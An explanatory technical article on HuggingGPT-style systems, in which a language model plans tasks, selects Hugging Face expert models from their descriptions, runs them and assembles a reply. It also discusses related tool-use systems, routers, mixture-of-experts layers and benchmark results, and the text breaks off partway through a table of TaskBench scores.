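# HuggingGPT-style task planning: language models that choose expert models instead of computing answers

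## What does it mean for a language model to choose experts instead of answering?

HuggingGPT is a system in which a large language model fulfils a request by passing the work to other machine-learning models. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia released it in March 2023 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The language model breaks a request into tasks, picks a specialised model for each task by reading short descriptions of the models, sends out the tasks, and writes a reply from the results. Several other groups were building related systems in the same months, but HuggingGPT is the best-known example.

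*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) works through a request like "describe this picture and count the objects", submitted with a photograph. The system's language model could read and write only text, so it had only the photograph's file name. From the request it produced a list of three tasks, one more than the user had asked for: image classification (naming the main subject), image captioning (writing a sentence about the scene) and object detection (drawing a labelled box round each thing in view). Three separate models then carried out the tasks: google/vit classified the picture, nlpconnect/vit-gpt2-image-captioning wrote the caption, and facebook/detr-resnet-101 found the objects. Each returned its result as text, and the language model turned the results into a description and a count.

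For a similar request, to count the objects in a picture, Shen and colleagues print the intermediate results, which show that the language model had little to work with. One expert returned the caption "a large jetliner sitting on top of an airport tarmac". The other returned eight entries, each with a label, a confidence score and box coordinates: two buses, two aeroplanes, two people and two trucks. The reply gave the number of objects as 8, the length of the list. If the detector had missed a truck, the answer would have been seven, and nothing in the text would have revealed the mistake. For another photograph, the experts' outputs conflicted. The classifier returned "tiger" with a score of 0.89, while the captioning model returned a sentence about a zebra. The controller chose the tiger, which may well have been right, but it had only those two pieces of text to go on.

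A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This input is called the prompt, and it can include instructions, worked examples and documents as well as the user's words. In a system like HuggingGPT, the language model is the controller, which many papers call the "orchestrator". It plans the tasks, chooses the models and writes the reply. Developers build or tune an expert model for a single kind of task, such as finding objects in images or turning text into speech. A generalist model handles many kinds of task itself, without calling experts.

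HuggingGPT takes its experts from the Hugging Face Hub, a public website where anyone can publish a trained model for others to download or run. Hugging Face, the company that runs the site, says it hosts over two million models. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports 2.96 million for August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. It also reports that about 86% of the models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and that 1.5% of all models account for 99.2% of downloads.

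A model's page on the Hub can include a model card, a document in which the developers describe the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card should cover the model's intended uses and limitations, its training data and settings, and its evaluation results. Metadata at the top of the card includes a tag for the type of task, which visitors can use to filter models on the Hub. Developers may leave sections out or publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. Below, "model description" means the text and metadata about an expert that the controller reads when it chooses.

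### What the design was for

Shen and colleagues started from three shortcomings of the language models of early 2023. These models read and wrote only text, so they could not process pictures or recordings. Many real requests also break down into sub-tasks, and something has to schedule these and pass results from one model to the next. And on some hard tasks, a language model given few or no examples still did worse than a fine-tuned model, which developers had trained further on examples of that task.

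These complaints are of different kinds, which affects how the design has aged. The restriction to text was a limit of particular products, and developers could remove it by building better ones. Requests will need coordination for as long as no single model can do every part of them. Researchers have to measure the gap to fine-tuned experts again for each task and each new generation of models.

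Other models could make up for all three if the language model had a way to work with them. HuggingGPT's central idea is that people can describe any AI model in words by summarising what it does, so a language model can manage other models through text alone. Shen and colleagues call this using language as a "generic interface". Once the prompt contains descriptions of several object detectors, picking one becomes a multiple-choice question about text, which is the kind of question language models are designed to answer.

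Someone has to write all those descriptions, and Shen and colleagues noticed that developers on sites like Hugging Face had already written them. A system that reads their descriptions can use a new expert as soon as its description exists, with no retraining and no change to the prompts.

A drawback is that the controller chooses a model from its written description, without having tried it. The sample descriptions in the paper vary a good deal in how much they would help. One begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything", which is useful mainly to readers who already know T5, an earlier text model. The description of the captioning model from the example above opens with the user name of the person who trained it and the software framework they used. Also, although new models can be added freely, the controller can plan only with task types from a fixed list, which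 had 24 entries at the time of the paper.

### The systems around it

Several groups developed the same idea around the same time. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 a few instructions paired with short programs. GPT-3 then writes a program for a new instruction, without access to the image. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules, which include vision models and plain image-processing or arithmetic code. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) instead used Codex, a code-writing model, to write ordinary Python. When asked how many muffins each child in a photograph can fairly have, the program calls a detector to find the eight muffins and two children, then divides eight by two.

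Both systems descend from Neural Module Networks, an older line of work that also split visual questions into steps for separate modules. Those earlier systems needed hand-tuned language parsers or difficult training to work out the steps, which Surís and colleagues say confined them to narrow domains. A language model that could already write code made most of that tuning and training unnecessary.

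*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to 22 vision models so that users could discuss and edit images. In place of an uploaded image, ChatGPT receives an invented exchange in its chat history that gives the file name and acknowledges that the image has arrived. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a language model to insert tool calls into the text it was writing. The five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system.

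In all four cases the builders decided in advance what the language model could call. Visual ChatGPT came closest to HuggingGPT, since ChatGPT chose among the vision models by reading each one's name, usage note, and input and output formats. But Wu and colleagues picked the 22 models and wrote the notes themselves. HuggingGPT's controller chose among models that strangers had published, using descriptions those strangers had written for human readers, although in practice it received only the most downloaded few for each task. This is a smaller novelty than the paper's talk of a step towards artificial general intelligence suggests. Still, it makes the system's quality depend on text that its builders neither wrote nor checked, and most of the interesting questions about the design follow from that.

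### Tool calls, routers and mixtures of experts

Toolformer illustrates ordinary tool use, in which the language model still answers and the tool fills a gap. While writing a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants passing a test, the model calls a calculator, receives 0.29, and continues with "29%". In HuggingGPT, the language model plans the tasks and words the answer, but expert models carry out the tasks. The choice of expert also affects the answer, because two object detectors can return different counts for the same photograph, whereas any correct calculator gives the same result.

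Tools and expert models are not sharply distinct. Toolformer's translator and question-answering system are themselves neural networks, and to a programmer, a call to an expert model is just another tool call. The HuggingGPT design differs from ordinary tool use in the planning and selection around the call.

A router is a component that sends a whole request to one model without breaking it into tasks. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a router as making a single decision, which maps one query to one model from a pool of independently trained language models. Routers are usually used to save money by sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive one. A router would pass "describe this picture and count the objects" to a single model, which would then have to do both. Many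 of the surveyed routers learn from records of how well each model answered past questions, whereas HuggingGPT's controller has model descriptions and download counts.

Recent routers have become more like controllers. *LLMRouter* (2026) presents a toolkit for building and comparing routers. One of them prompts a fine-tuned language model with the query and a list of candidate models, and the language model writes out the name of the chosen candidate. This is very close to HuggingGPT's selection step. The router in *Router-R1* (2025) is itself a capable language model that alternates between reasoning and calling other models over several rounds, then combines their answers. It is a controller in most respects, though it works with other language models rather than image or speech experts.

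According to experiments in the *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), the best model for one role in a multi-step pipeline depends on which models fill the other roles. A system that chooses a model separately for each call can therefore miss the best combination. The same objection applies to HuggingGPT, because its controller considers the whole request when it plans but then picks a model for each task separately.

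The word "expert" causes a different confusion. In a mixture-of-experts network, certain layers of a single neural network contain many small sub-networks, and a gating component switches on only a few of them at a time. With $N$ sub-networks $E_1, \dots, E_N$, the output of such a layer for an input $x$ is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the gate gives to sub-network $i$. The gate keeps the $k$ largest weights and sets the others to zero, so the sub-networks with zero weight need not run at all. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer with 64 experts, of which two contribute to each prediction. The selection commonly happens again for every token (a word or a piece of a word), as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains, where HuggingGPT makes one selection per task.

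The experts in a mixture-of-experts network are parts of one model. Developers train them together and don't publish a separate model card for each, and none could caption a photograph on its own. The gate computes its weights from numbers inside the network and uses no written descriptions. According to *xRouter* (2025), the term "expert" first referred to specialised sub-networks, and researchers have since extended it to whole models that a system routes between. Both senses can apply at once, because a controller may itself be a mixture-of-experts network. Gemini 3 Pro has that architecture, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

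### What has changed since 2023

Gemini 3 Pro also takes in images, audio and video along with text, so a user could give it the airport photograph and ask for the count. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts the same inputs and produces video. Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on 2 December 2026, replies in speech as well as text, according to TrustList's directory entry *Gemini 4 Live*. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents a model for laptops that handles several kinds of input.

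The first of the 2023 limits has therefore largely disappeared. A controller built on a leading model of 2026 can examine the picture itself, so its builders need another reason to send it to an expert model. The expert may do a particular job better or more cheaply than the generalist, which the builders can test by measuring both. Or the user may want something that the controller cannot produce. Gemini 3 Pro accepts many kinds of input but outputs only text, so a user who wants the description read aloud still needs a second model.

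## How does a request become a plan, a set of model calls and a reply?

HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages: planning, model selection, execution and reply. The controller does all of them except execution, in which ordinary software runs the expert models and passes files and text between them. Shen and colleagues used three OpenAI language models as controllers (gpt-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003 and gpt-4). They trained none of them for the job, so a general chat model's ability to act as a planner here comes from the prompts and the surrounding code.

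The fullest example in the HuggingGPT paper starts with a photograph of a boy. The user asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, and then for a spoken description of the new picture. Almost every step needs the output of an earlier one, which makes the example a good test of the system.

The team also released a demonstration program. The copy posted as Hugging Face's *awesome chat* follows the paper's outline but must also deal with missing models, malformed plans and slow servers. Some of its shortcuts change which decisions are left to the controller.

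### Writing the plan

The controller starts by writing a task plan, a list of the tasks to run. Each task in it is a short record in JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably. A record has four slots:

- `task` gives the type of task, such as object detection.
- `id` is a number that other tasks can refer to.
- `dep` lists the ids of the tasks that must finish first, or -1 if there are none.
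- `args` holds the inputs, which can be text or the addresses of image, audio or video files.

For example, `{"task": "image-to-text", "id": 4, "dep": [1], "args": {"image": "<resource>-1"}}` is a task to caption a picture that task 1 will produce. The picture does not exist yet when the controller writes this record, so the controller uses the placeholder `<resource>-1`, which the software later replaces with the picture's real address.

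The planning prompt describes this format, lists the task types the controller may use, and includes a note that the order of tasks matters. The controller should return an empty list if it cannot turn the request into tasks. Worked examples and the chat log follow these instructions.

Of the 24 task types, nine are for language, nine for images, four for audio and two for video. Each type takes a fixed kind of input. For example, speech recognition takes audio, and visual question answering takes an image and a question. A fixed list keeps the controller from planning a task for which the system has no expert, but some requests don't fit the list. One user in the paper asks for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. No task type adds sound to a video, so the plan produces a video and a separate recording. The printed list also differs slightly from the one the system uses, since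 another example uses depth estimation, which isn't on the printed list.

A program has to act on the plan, so a stray word or a missing bracket can stop everything. Shen and colleagues took two precautions in how the language model generates text. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice. They set the temperature to 0, at which the model always writes the token with the highest score. They also added 0.2 to the scores of formatting characters such as braces. If a brace has score $z_b$ and its best rival has score $z_r$, the model writes the brace whenever

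$$z_b + 0.2 > z_r.$$

The bonus therefore matters only when the brace's score was already within 0.2 of the highest score. With random sampling at temperature 1, it would multiply the odds of a brace by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. This effect is small, so the demonstration program still needs a fallback. If the program cannot read the plan, or if the plan is empty, it passes the conversation to the language model for an ordinary chat reply. If the user asked about a photograph, the language model answers after receiving only the file name.

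#### What the worked examples teach

The worked examples in the prompt, which Shen and colleagues call demonstrations, each pair a request with the plan it should produce. They show the controller how to fill in the slots, how to link one task to another, and how many tasks to plan for a request.

In one demonstration in the prompt, the user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. The example plan has four tasks, all on the same image: captioning, classification, object detection and visual question answering. The user asked only two things, and a visual question-answering model can take both. The controller thus learns from the prompt to split a request into more tasks than the user named. When Shen and colleagues asked the same kind of question about the tiger photograph, the controller planned three tasks. A request to describe a picture of dogs in as much detail as possible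 led to five.

Running several expert models on the same picture can be reasonable, because each one gives a text-only controller more information about it. If the captioning model omits a tiger, the classifier may still identify it. But each added task takes computing time and produces another result that may conflict with the others. In the version for LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, the planning prompt specifies "as few tasks as possible" that still resolve the request. This lighter version came out in July 2023, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

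The paper's examples illustrate how the system works, but some of them can't be unedited logs. The results for the dog example include a detector output listing a bus, an aeroplane and a person. Their scores and coordinates are exactly the same as those of three entries for the airport photograph, so someone evidently copied them across.

#### Earlier turns of the conversation

The prompt includes the chat log so that a user can refer back to "the above image". The controller has to find the right file name in the log and copy it into the plan. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text, called the context length, and a long conversation may not fit. The copy of the program on Hugging Face drops the oldest two messages at a time until more than 800 tokens remain free for the plan. This can remove the file name of an early picture from the prompt.

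Shen and colleagues present a three-turn conversation as evidence that the system keeps track of earlier files. The user asks for an edge drawing of `example.jpg`, then for a new picture of a zoo based on that drawing, then for the objects in the new picture. But the printed plan for the second turn refers to `example.jpg`, the original photograph, even though the edge drawing had its own file name. This could be another copying slip or a real planning error. In a real run, the software could not detect the mistake, because `example.jpg` is a valid image.

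#### One plan, written in advance

HuggingGPT's controller writes the entire plan in a single call, before any expert has run. Other agent programs of the time, such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, asked the language model for the next step after each step. Shen and colleagues decline to say which approach is better. Planning step by step takes many more calls, and one bad step can send the program into an endless loop. Planning everything at once is quick and always ends, but some steps may be wrong, and the controller cannot revise the plan after an unexpected result.

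For the picture of the girl, the plan has six tasks. With the tasks numbered in the order in which they can run, it looks like this:

| Wave | id | Task | Input | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pose detection | The boy's photograph | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 | Image generation from a pose and text | `<resource>-0` and a text about a girl reading | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | Image classification | `<resource>-1` | 1 |
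| 3 | 3 | Object detection | `<resource>-1` | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Image captioning | `<resource>-1` | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | Text to speech | `<resource>-4` | 4 |

Drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each task to the tasks that need its output, the plan is a chain that fans out after the second task:

```
0 pose → 1 new picture → 2 classification
                       → 3 object detection
                       → 4 caption → 5 speech
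```

Shen and colleagues count three tasks in the user's request: finding the pose, generating the picture and describing it aloud. The controller added three more, of which only captioning is necessary, because it produces the text that the text-to-speech model reads. No other task in the plan uses the results of classification or object detection, so removing them would change the written reply but leave the recording the same.

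### Choosing a model for each task

The plan names types of task, so the system still has to find a model for each one. The controller can't compare every model on the Hub because their descriptions wouldn't fit in its context. Shen and colleagues mention 32,000 tokens as the longest context then available. At 100 tokens per description, that would fit 320 models. The nearly three million models now on the Hub would need about 300 million tokens.

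The system therefore shortens the list before passing it to the controller. It keeps only the models whose tag matches the task type, ranks them by downloads on Hugging Face, and takes the top $K$ as candidates. The selection prompt gives the controller the user's request, the task, and each candidate's id, metadata and description. The controller must return the id of one model and a reason for choosing it, again in JSON.

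Shen and colleagues describe the choice of model as a single-choice question, a format that makes the answer easy for a program to use. If the demonstration program cannot parse the answer as JSON, it searches the text for anything that looks like an id and a reason.

In one example, a user asks the system to read an image of an invoice aloud. The task type is image-to-text, which covers both models that caption scenes and models that transcribe printed words. The controller chooses `microsoft/trocr-base-printed`, a transcription model, which returns the invoice number. To make that choice, the controller needed the model descriptions and the user's word "read", because both kinds of model share the same tag and download counts don't show what a model does.

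Task types can also be too coarse for the controller to choose a suitable model. In an example about counting zebras, the system used a text-classification model for judging sentiment to confirm that the pictures contained zebras.

#### What the download ranking assumes

Shen and colleagues justify the ranking by downloads in a footnote, which says they think downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality "to some extent". They are surely right about popularity, which is more or less what a download count measures. Quality is a bigger assumption, and they don't test it.

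A model's download count is plausibly related to its quality, because people tend to abandon models that don't work, and a widely used model has had more chances for someone to find its faults. But people also download a model because a tutorial uses it, because it is small enough for their computer, or because it has been around for years. An excellent model for reading chest X-rays may have few downloads because few people need one. If a user asks about an X-ray, the most popular image classifiers will fill the candidate list.

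The effect on the final choice is easy to state. Let $M_t$ be all the models tagged for task $t$, let $C_K(t)$ be the $K$ most downloaded of them, and let $q(m)$ be how well model $m$ would do on the user's input. Whichever model $m^*$ the controller chooses,

$$q(m^*) \;\le\; \max_{m \in C_K(t)} q(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M_t} q(m).$$

A better controller can choose the best model among the candidates, but it cannot choose an even better model that the ranking left out.

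The ranking also weakens one of the design's main attractions, that the system can use a new expert as soon as someone writes a description of it. A new model starts with no downloads, so its description, however good, doesn't reach the controller until the model ranks in the top $K$ for its task type. The exception is a task type with fewer than $K$ models, such as text-to-video, for which only one model was available according to the reply in one example.

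#### What the program does in practice

The demonstration program on Hugging Face departs from this procedure. It takes the first 20 models of the right type from a stored file and queries the servers to find which are ready to run. It stops once enough have answered, ten by default. If more than that are ready, the speed of the servers' replies partly determines which models become candidates. It then cuts each description to a maximum length, so a warning near the end of a long description may never reach the controller.

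The controller also receives each candidate's number of "likes" instead of its number of downloads. This seems inconsistent with the paper's airport example, where one reason given in the reply for choosing the object detector is that it has the most downloads.

For some tasks the program skips the step of choosing a model. If only one candidate is ready, it uses that one. It sends five of the language task types, including translation and summarisation, to ChatGPT itself, with the stock reason that ChatGPT performs well on some language tasks too. A generalist model then answers these tasks directly, although the plan makes them look delegated.

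The program also makes a fixed choice for pose tasks. It sends them to ControlNet, a family of models that steer an image generator with a sketch, a depth map or a pose, and fills in the reason itself as "ControlNet is the best model for this task." In the example of the girl, the controller would therefore choose models for four of the six tasks. The record would contain six reasons in the same format, including two that the controller did not write.

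### Running the models

An expert model can run on the user's own machine or on Hugging Face's servers, which the paper calls local and cloud endpoints. Local endpoints are fast but cover few models, because someone has to download each model and keep it in memory. Cloud endpoints are slower but cover many more models, though not all. HuggingGPT uses the cloud only when the chosen model is not available locally. In the demonstration program, the ControlNet models run only locally, so a user who relies entirely on the cloud cannot generate the picture of the girl.

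The plan determines the order of the work. In the first wave, the pose detector receives the boy's photograph and returns a picture of his pose. The software saves this picture as, say, `pose.jpg` and replaces the placeholder `<resource>-0` in task 1 with that file name. In the second wave, the image generator receives `pose.jpg` and the text about a girl reading, and returns a new picture, say `girl.jpg`. The software then replaces `<resource>-1` with `girl.jpg` in the three tasks that contain it.

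The classifier, the object detector and the captioning model can then run at the same time, because none depends on another's output. When the caption comes back, it replaces `<resource>-4`, and the speech model reads it aloud. The speech model receives only the text, with no information about its source or reliability, so the recording will repeat any error in the caption.

A task can also depend on more than one other task. In a related example, a user asks for a picture that combines the pose from one photograph with a description of another. Pose detection and captioning start at once. When both have finished, the image generator uses the pose as its image input and the caption ("a young boy is riding a bike with a basket") as its text input.

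#### How much time the parallel runs save

Running tasks in parallel makes up for some of the time that splitting costs. If task $t$ takes $r(t)$ seconds to run, it finishes at time

$$f(t) = r(t) + \max_{s \in \mathrm{dep}(t)} f(s),$$

where the maximum is zero for a task with no dependencies. For the six-task plan, the last result therefore arrives after

$$r_0 + r_1 + \max(r_2,\; r_3,\; r_4 + r_5)$$

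seconds, leaving aside the controller's own calls. If every expert takes five seconds, the total is 20 seconds, compared with 30 for running them one after another. The formula also shows that the two unnecessary tasks are nearly free in waiting time. Object detection delays the reply only if it takes longer than captioning and speech together. The speech model doesn't have to wait for the whole third wave, because it needs only the caption.

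Extra tasks can add calls to the controller. A plan with $n$ tasks needs one call to write the plan, up to $n$ to choose models and one to write the reply, which makes eight for the picture of the girl. Shen and colleagues list these repeated calls among the system's limitations because each one makes the user wait longer.

#### When a step goes wrong

A plan records each dependency in both the `dep` slot and the placeholder in `args`. These can conflict, for instance when a task uses the output of task 1 but lists no dependency. The program on Hugging Face therefore erases the controller's `dep` entries and rebuilds them from the placeholders. This is sensible because a missing input is the usual reason for a task to wait, but it means the controller cannot make one task follow another for any other reason.

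The program also deletes any dependency on a task with the same or a higher id. Each task can then wait only for tasks with lower ids, which makes circular waiting impossible. But a task that loses its dependency this way starts immediately, even if its input doesn't exist yet.

A failure can spread less obviously by giving later tasks the wrong input. In the copy on Hugging Face, a task may start once every task it waits for has returned something, even an error message. Suppose the image generator fails. The captioning model needs `girl.jpg`, which does not exist, so the program substitutes `pose.jpg`, the image that the failed task had received as input. The captioning model then describes the picture of the boy's pose, and the speech model reads out that description as if it were about the girl.

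The substitution is sometimes appropriate. An object detector returns boxes and labels, so a later task that takes "the image" from that step as input should usually get the original photograph. But the program also applies this rule when the earlier task has failed. The error message stays in the results, so the controller can still mention it in the reply.

The program also limits how long it waits. It checks about every half-second whether another task can start, and stops checking after roughly 40 seconds of waiting in total. Tasks already running may finish, but the rest never start. If finding the pose and generating the picture took 45 seconds together, the user could get the picture but no recording.

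### Writing the reply

In the last stage, the controller receives the user's request, the plan, the chosen models with the reasons for each choice, and the results. It is prompted to answer the request directly first, then describe the process and findings in the first person. The reply should give the full path of any file that an expert model produced, or state that the controller could not do the job if there are no results. In one example, the reply gave the path of a finished picture and then more or less repeated the last instruction, telling the user that the controller would report failure if the results were empty.

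Most results reach the controller in a structured form. A question-answering model, for example, returns several possible answers with a score for each. Shen and colleagues kept this detail so that the controller could weigh the results and attach a confidence level to its answer, instead of just joining the outputs together. But the scores come from different models, so a 0.9 from a classifier may not mean the same as a 0.9 from a detector. The prompt includes no rule for comparing them, and nothing ensures that the controller reports them accurately.

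In the example of the girl, the controller has only file names for the picture and the recording it is about to present. Its information about the picture comes from the caption, the class labels and the detected objects, so classification and object detection are of some use after all. If the detector found a dog and no person, the controller could treat that as evidence that the image generator had made a mistake.

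The controller could do little about the problem, though, because the plan is finished by then and the controller is prompted to describe the results. It can mention the problem in its reply, but it can't try the picture again until the user asks.

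## How good are the plans?

HuggingGPT's controller cannot revise a plan once the expert models start running, so a bad plan usually leads to a bad answer. In 2023, GPT-4 produced correct plans for about half of a small set of complex requests. Models from 2025 and early 2026 handle short jobs much more reliably, but they still tend to get some part of a long job wrong.

### Scoring a plan

Researchers usually score a plan by comparing it with a reference plan for the same request. Shen and colleagues compared only the types of task in the two plans, not the inputs, so a plan to caption the wrong photograph scores as well as a plan to caption the right one.

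If a request needs only one task, the plan is correct when it names the right task type. For longer plans they used an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of planned tasks that are in the reference) with recall $R$ (the share of reference tasks that are in the plan):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference plan for "describe this picture and count the objects" contains captioning and object detection. HuggingGPT's plan also included image classification, so its precision would be 2/3, its recall 1 and its F1 score 0.8. The extra task lowers the score even if it doesn't harm the user.

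F1 does not account for the order of tasks. For tasks that run in sequence, Shen and colleagues added the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the plan into the reference. They scaled it for length, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means nothing matches. For example, if the reference is pose detection, image generation, captioning and speech, and the plan leaves out captioning, one insertion fixes the plan, so the distance is 1/4.

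Plans that branch are harder to score because several arrangements may work equally well, so Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge them. It received the request, the plan, and examples of good and bad planning, and returned "yes" or "no" with a reason. They warn that these judgments are not always correct.

### HuggingGPT's results in 2023

The main test set had 3,497 requests. GPT-4 wrote the reference plans because writing them all by hand would have taken too long. It labeled 1,450 requests as needing one task, 1,917 as needing a sequence of tasks and 130 as needing a branching graph. GPT-3.5 named the right task for 52.62% of the single-task requests and had an F1 score of about 52% on each of the other two groups. Vicuna-7b, a small open model, scored 23.86% on single-task requests.

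Human experts wrote reference plans for only 46 requests, chosen for their complexity. GPT-4 planned 41.36% of the task sequences correctly, and GPT-3.5 planned 18.18%. For task graphs, GPT-4 was correct 58.33% of the time and GPT-3.5 20.83%.

GPT-4 was clearly the better planner, but the exact scores are uncertain. The paper lists 24 sequences and 22 graphs, yet GPT-3.5's scores match 4 out of 22 for sequences and 5 out of 24 for graphs, so someone probably swapped the two counts. With either count, one request changes the score by more than four percentage points. If GPT-4 got 14 of 24 graphs right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 76%.

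#### GPT-4 as both author and judge

GPT-4 generated the reference plans for the large test, so the test measures how often a controller's plans match GPT-4's. If a reference plan is based on a misreading of the request, a correct plan loses marks.

GPT-4 disagreed with its own labels about a third of the time. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues varied the worked examples in the planning prompt. As the number of task types in the examples rose from two to ten, accuracy on single-task requests rose from 43.31% to 52.83% for GPT-3.5 and from 65.59% to 67.52% for GPT-4. Only the GPT-4-labelled set contains single-task requests, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4's labels. GPT-3.5's 52.62% therefore looks better when compared with GPT-4's own score than with 100%.

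The judge has a similar weakness, since a model that makes a mistake when planning may well accept the same mistake when judging. This could affect even the scores on the human-labelled graphs. The paper defines accuracy on graphs as the share of plans that GPT-4 approves, and GPT-4's accuracy of 58.33% is higher than its F1 score of 49.28% on the same requests. That would be odd if only exact matches with the human plan counted as correct. The best-known figure for GPT-4's planning may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's grading of its own plans.

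Later researchers have at least used different models as planner and judge. *TPS-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and scheduling, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge models from other developers. Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

### Where HuggingGPT's requests failed

Shen and colleagues also had three experts follow 130 requests through the whole system. Each request was made up to need three to five task types picked beforehand. The experts assessed whether the plan and the chosen models could run, whether they made sense for the request, and whether the final result satisfied it.

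With GPT-3.5 as controller, 91.22% of plans could run and 78.47% were rational. Of the model choices, 93.89% could run and 84.29% were rational. The system resolved 82 of the 130 requests (63.08%).

If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of requests with both a rational plan and rational model choices is

$$0.7847 \times 0.8429 \approx 0.661.$$

This is only three percentage points above the share that the system resolved. Planning and selection errors could account for about 34 of the 37 percentage points of failure, leaving about three for errors by the experts themselves or in the final reply.

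This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, but hard requests may well cause both at once. If every request with irrational model choices also had an irrational plan, 78.5% of requests would have been free of both errors, and something else would have to explain more than 15 points of failure. If the two errors never occurred on the same request, only 62.8% would have been free of both. The calculation also treats every irrational plan as a failure, although a plan with a pointless extra task can still produce a good answer.

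Plan quality explains less of the final result when the controller is weaker. With Vicuna-13b, 58.41% of plans were rational but the system resolved only 15.64% of requests, so most of the rational plans must have failed at a later stage.

### How errors add up

Even a good controller runs into trouble on long plans. If a job has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is $s^n$:

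| Success per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The rule assumes that every step is necessary and that failures can't be repaired, but neither is always true. In the six-task plan for the picture of the girl, only four tasks affect the recording, so $n$ is 4 for a user who wants just the recording.

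*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) provides a rough check of the rule. Its agent answers questions by calling tools that search a database of linked facts. With DeepSeek V4-Pro-Think as the language model, the agent made 12.1 calls per question, and 0.5% of calls failed. The rule predicts at least one failed call in about 6% of questions, and the paper reports 5.4%.

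The rule is less accurate for GPT-5 Nano, a small model. It made about 11 calls per question and 10.2% of them failed, so the rule predicts at least one failed call in roughly 70% of questions. The actual share was 51.6%, so the failures must have clustered in certain questions. GPT-5 Nano also answered 70.5% of questions correctly, though only 48.4% had no failed calls, so it must have recovered from a failure in at least 22% of all questions.

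Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on jobs that required a known number of function calls. GPT-5 completed 72.5% of five-call jobs, and GPT-4.1 completed 12.0%. If GPT-5 had stayed equally reliable per call, it would have completed 53% of ten-call jobs and 28% of twenty-call jobs, but it completed only 15% of extended sequences. GPT-5 also made more calls when it failed than when it succeeded, which suggests that it had trouble recovering from errors.

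### TaskBench

The 46 human-labelled requests were too few for a serious comparison of controllers. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark by the same lead researchers, contains 17,331 test items built by working backwards from plans to requests.

TaskBench starts with a graph of tools, where a link joins two tools if one can use the other's output. In the Hugging Face part of the benchmark, the 23 tools are task types like those in HuggingGPT, and 225 links connect them. For example, a text-to-speech tool can use the output of a captioning tool. Two other parts cover multimedia tools, such as video editors, and everyday services, such as web search and shopping.

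The researchers then drew a small piece of the graph at random, which could be a single tool, a chain or a branching graph with up to ten tools. GPT-4 wrote a user request that would call for exactly those tools in that arrangement and filled in the inputs. Automatic checks removed items whose request and plan did not match, and people reviewed the results.

Working backwards may not fully solve the labelling problem, because GPT-4 can write a request that fits the plan only loosely, even though the plan exists first. When three experts rated 50 items, the match between plan and request averaged 3.66 out of 5. Items for which GPT-4 chose its own tools averaged 3.64, so working backwards barely affected the match. It made the requests more natural (3.89 against 2.18) and more complex (4.01 against 2.01).

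#### Scores for tasks, links and inputs

TaskBench separately scores the parts of a plan that HuggingGPT's tests had combined or ignored. The node score is an F1 for tasks. The edge score is an F1 for links between tasks, and a link counts as correct only if both ends are right. Two more F1 scores measure whether the plan names the right kinds of input and whether it also gives them the right values.

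The plan for the picture of the girl, which has six tasks and five links, shows why links need their own score. Suppose a controller plans all six tasks but has the captioning model read the original photograph of the boy. The user would then receive a picture of a girl with a recording about a boy. The task F1 would still be 1, but only four of the five links would remain, so the link F1 would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

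On the Hugging Face part, GPT-4 scored 81.54% for tasks and 54.70% for links. It scored 77.31% for input names and 60.86% when the values also had to be correct. All the models scored lower on links than on tasks. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in more recent benchmarks, where agents often fail because they connect tools wrongly, even when each tool is a reasonable choice.

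#### TaskBench scores since 2023

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, tested two newer models on 500 requests from each part of TaskBench. They also counted how often the whole plan matched the reference exactly. These are the results for the Hugging Face part, together with those of a small model that You, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLIFT*, trained on TaskBench examples:

| Controller | Task F1 | Link F1 | Whole plan correct | Source |
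|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% | 33.4% | Not reported | Shen and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 81.5% | 54.7% | Not reported | Shen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 55.3% | 34.2% | Hao and colleagues |
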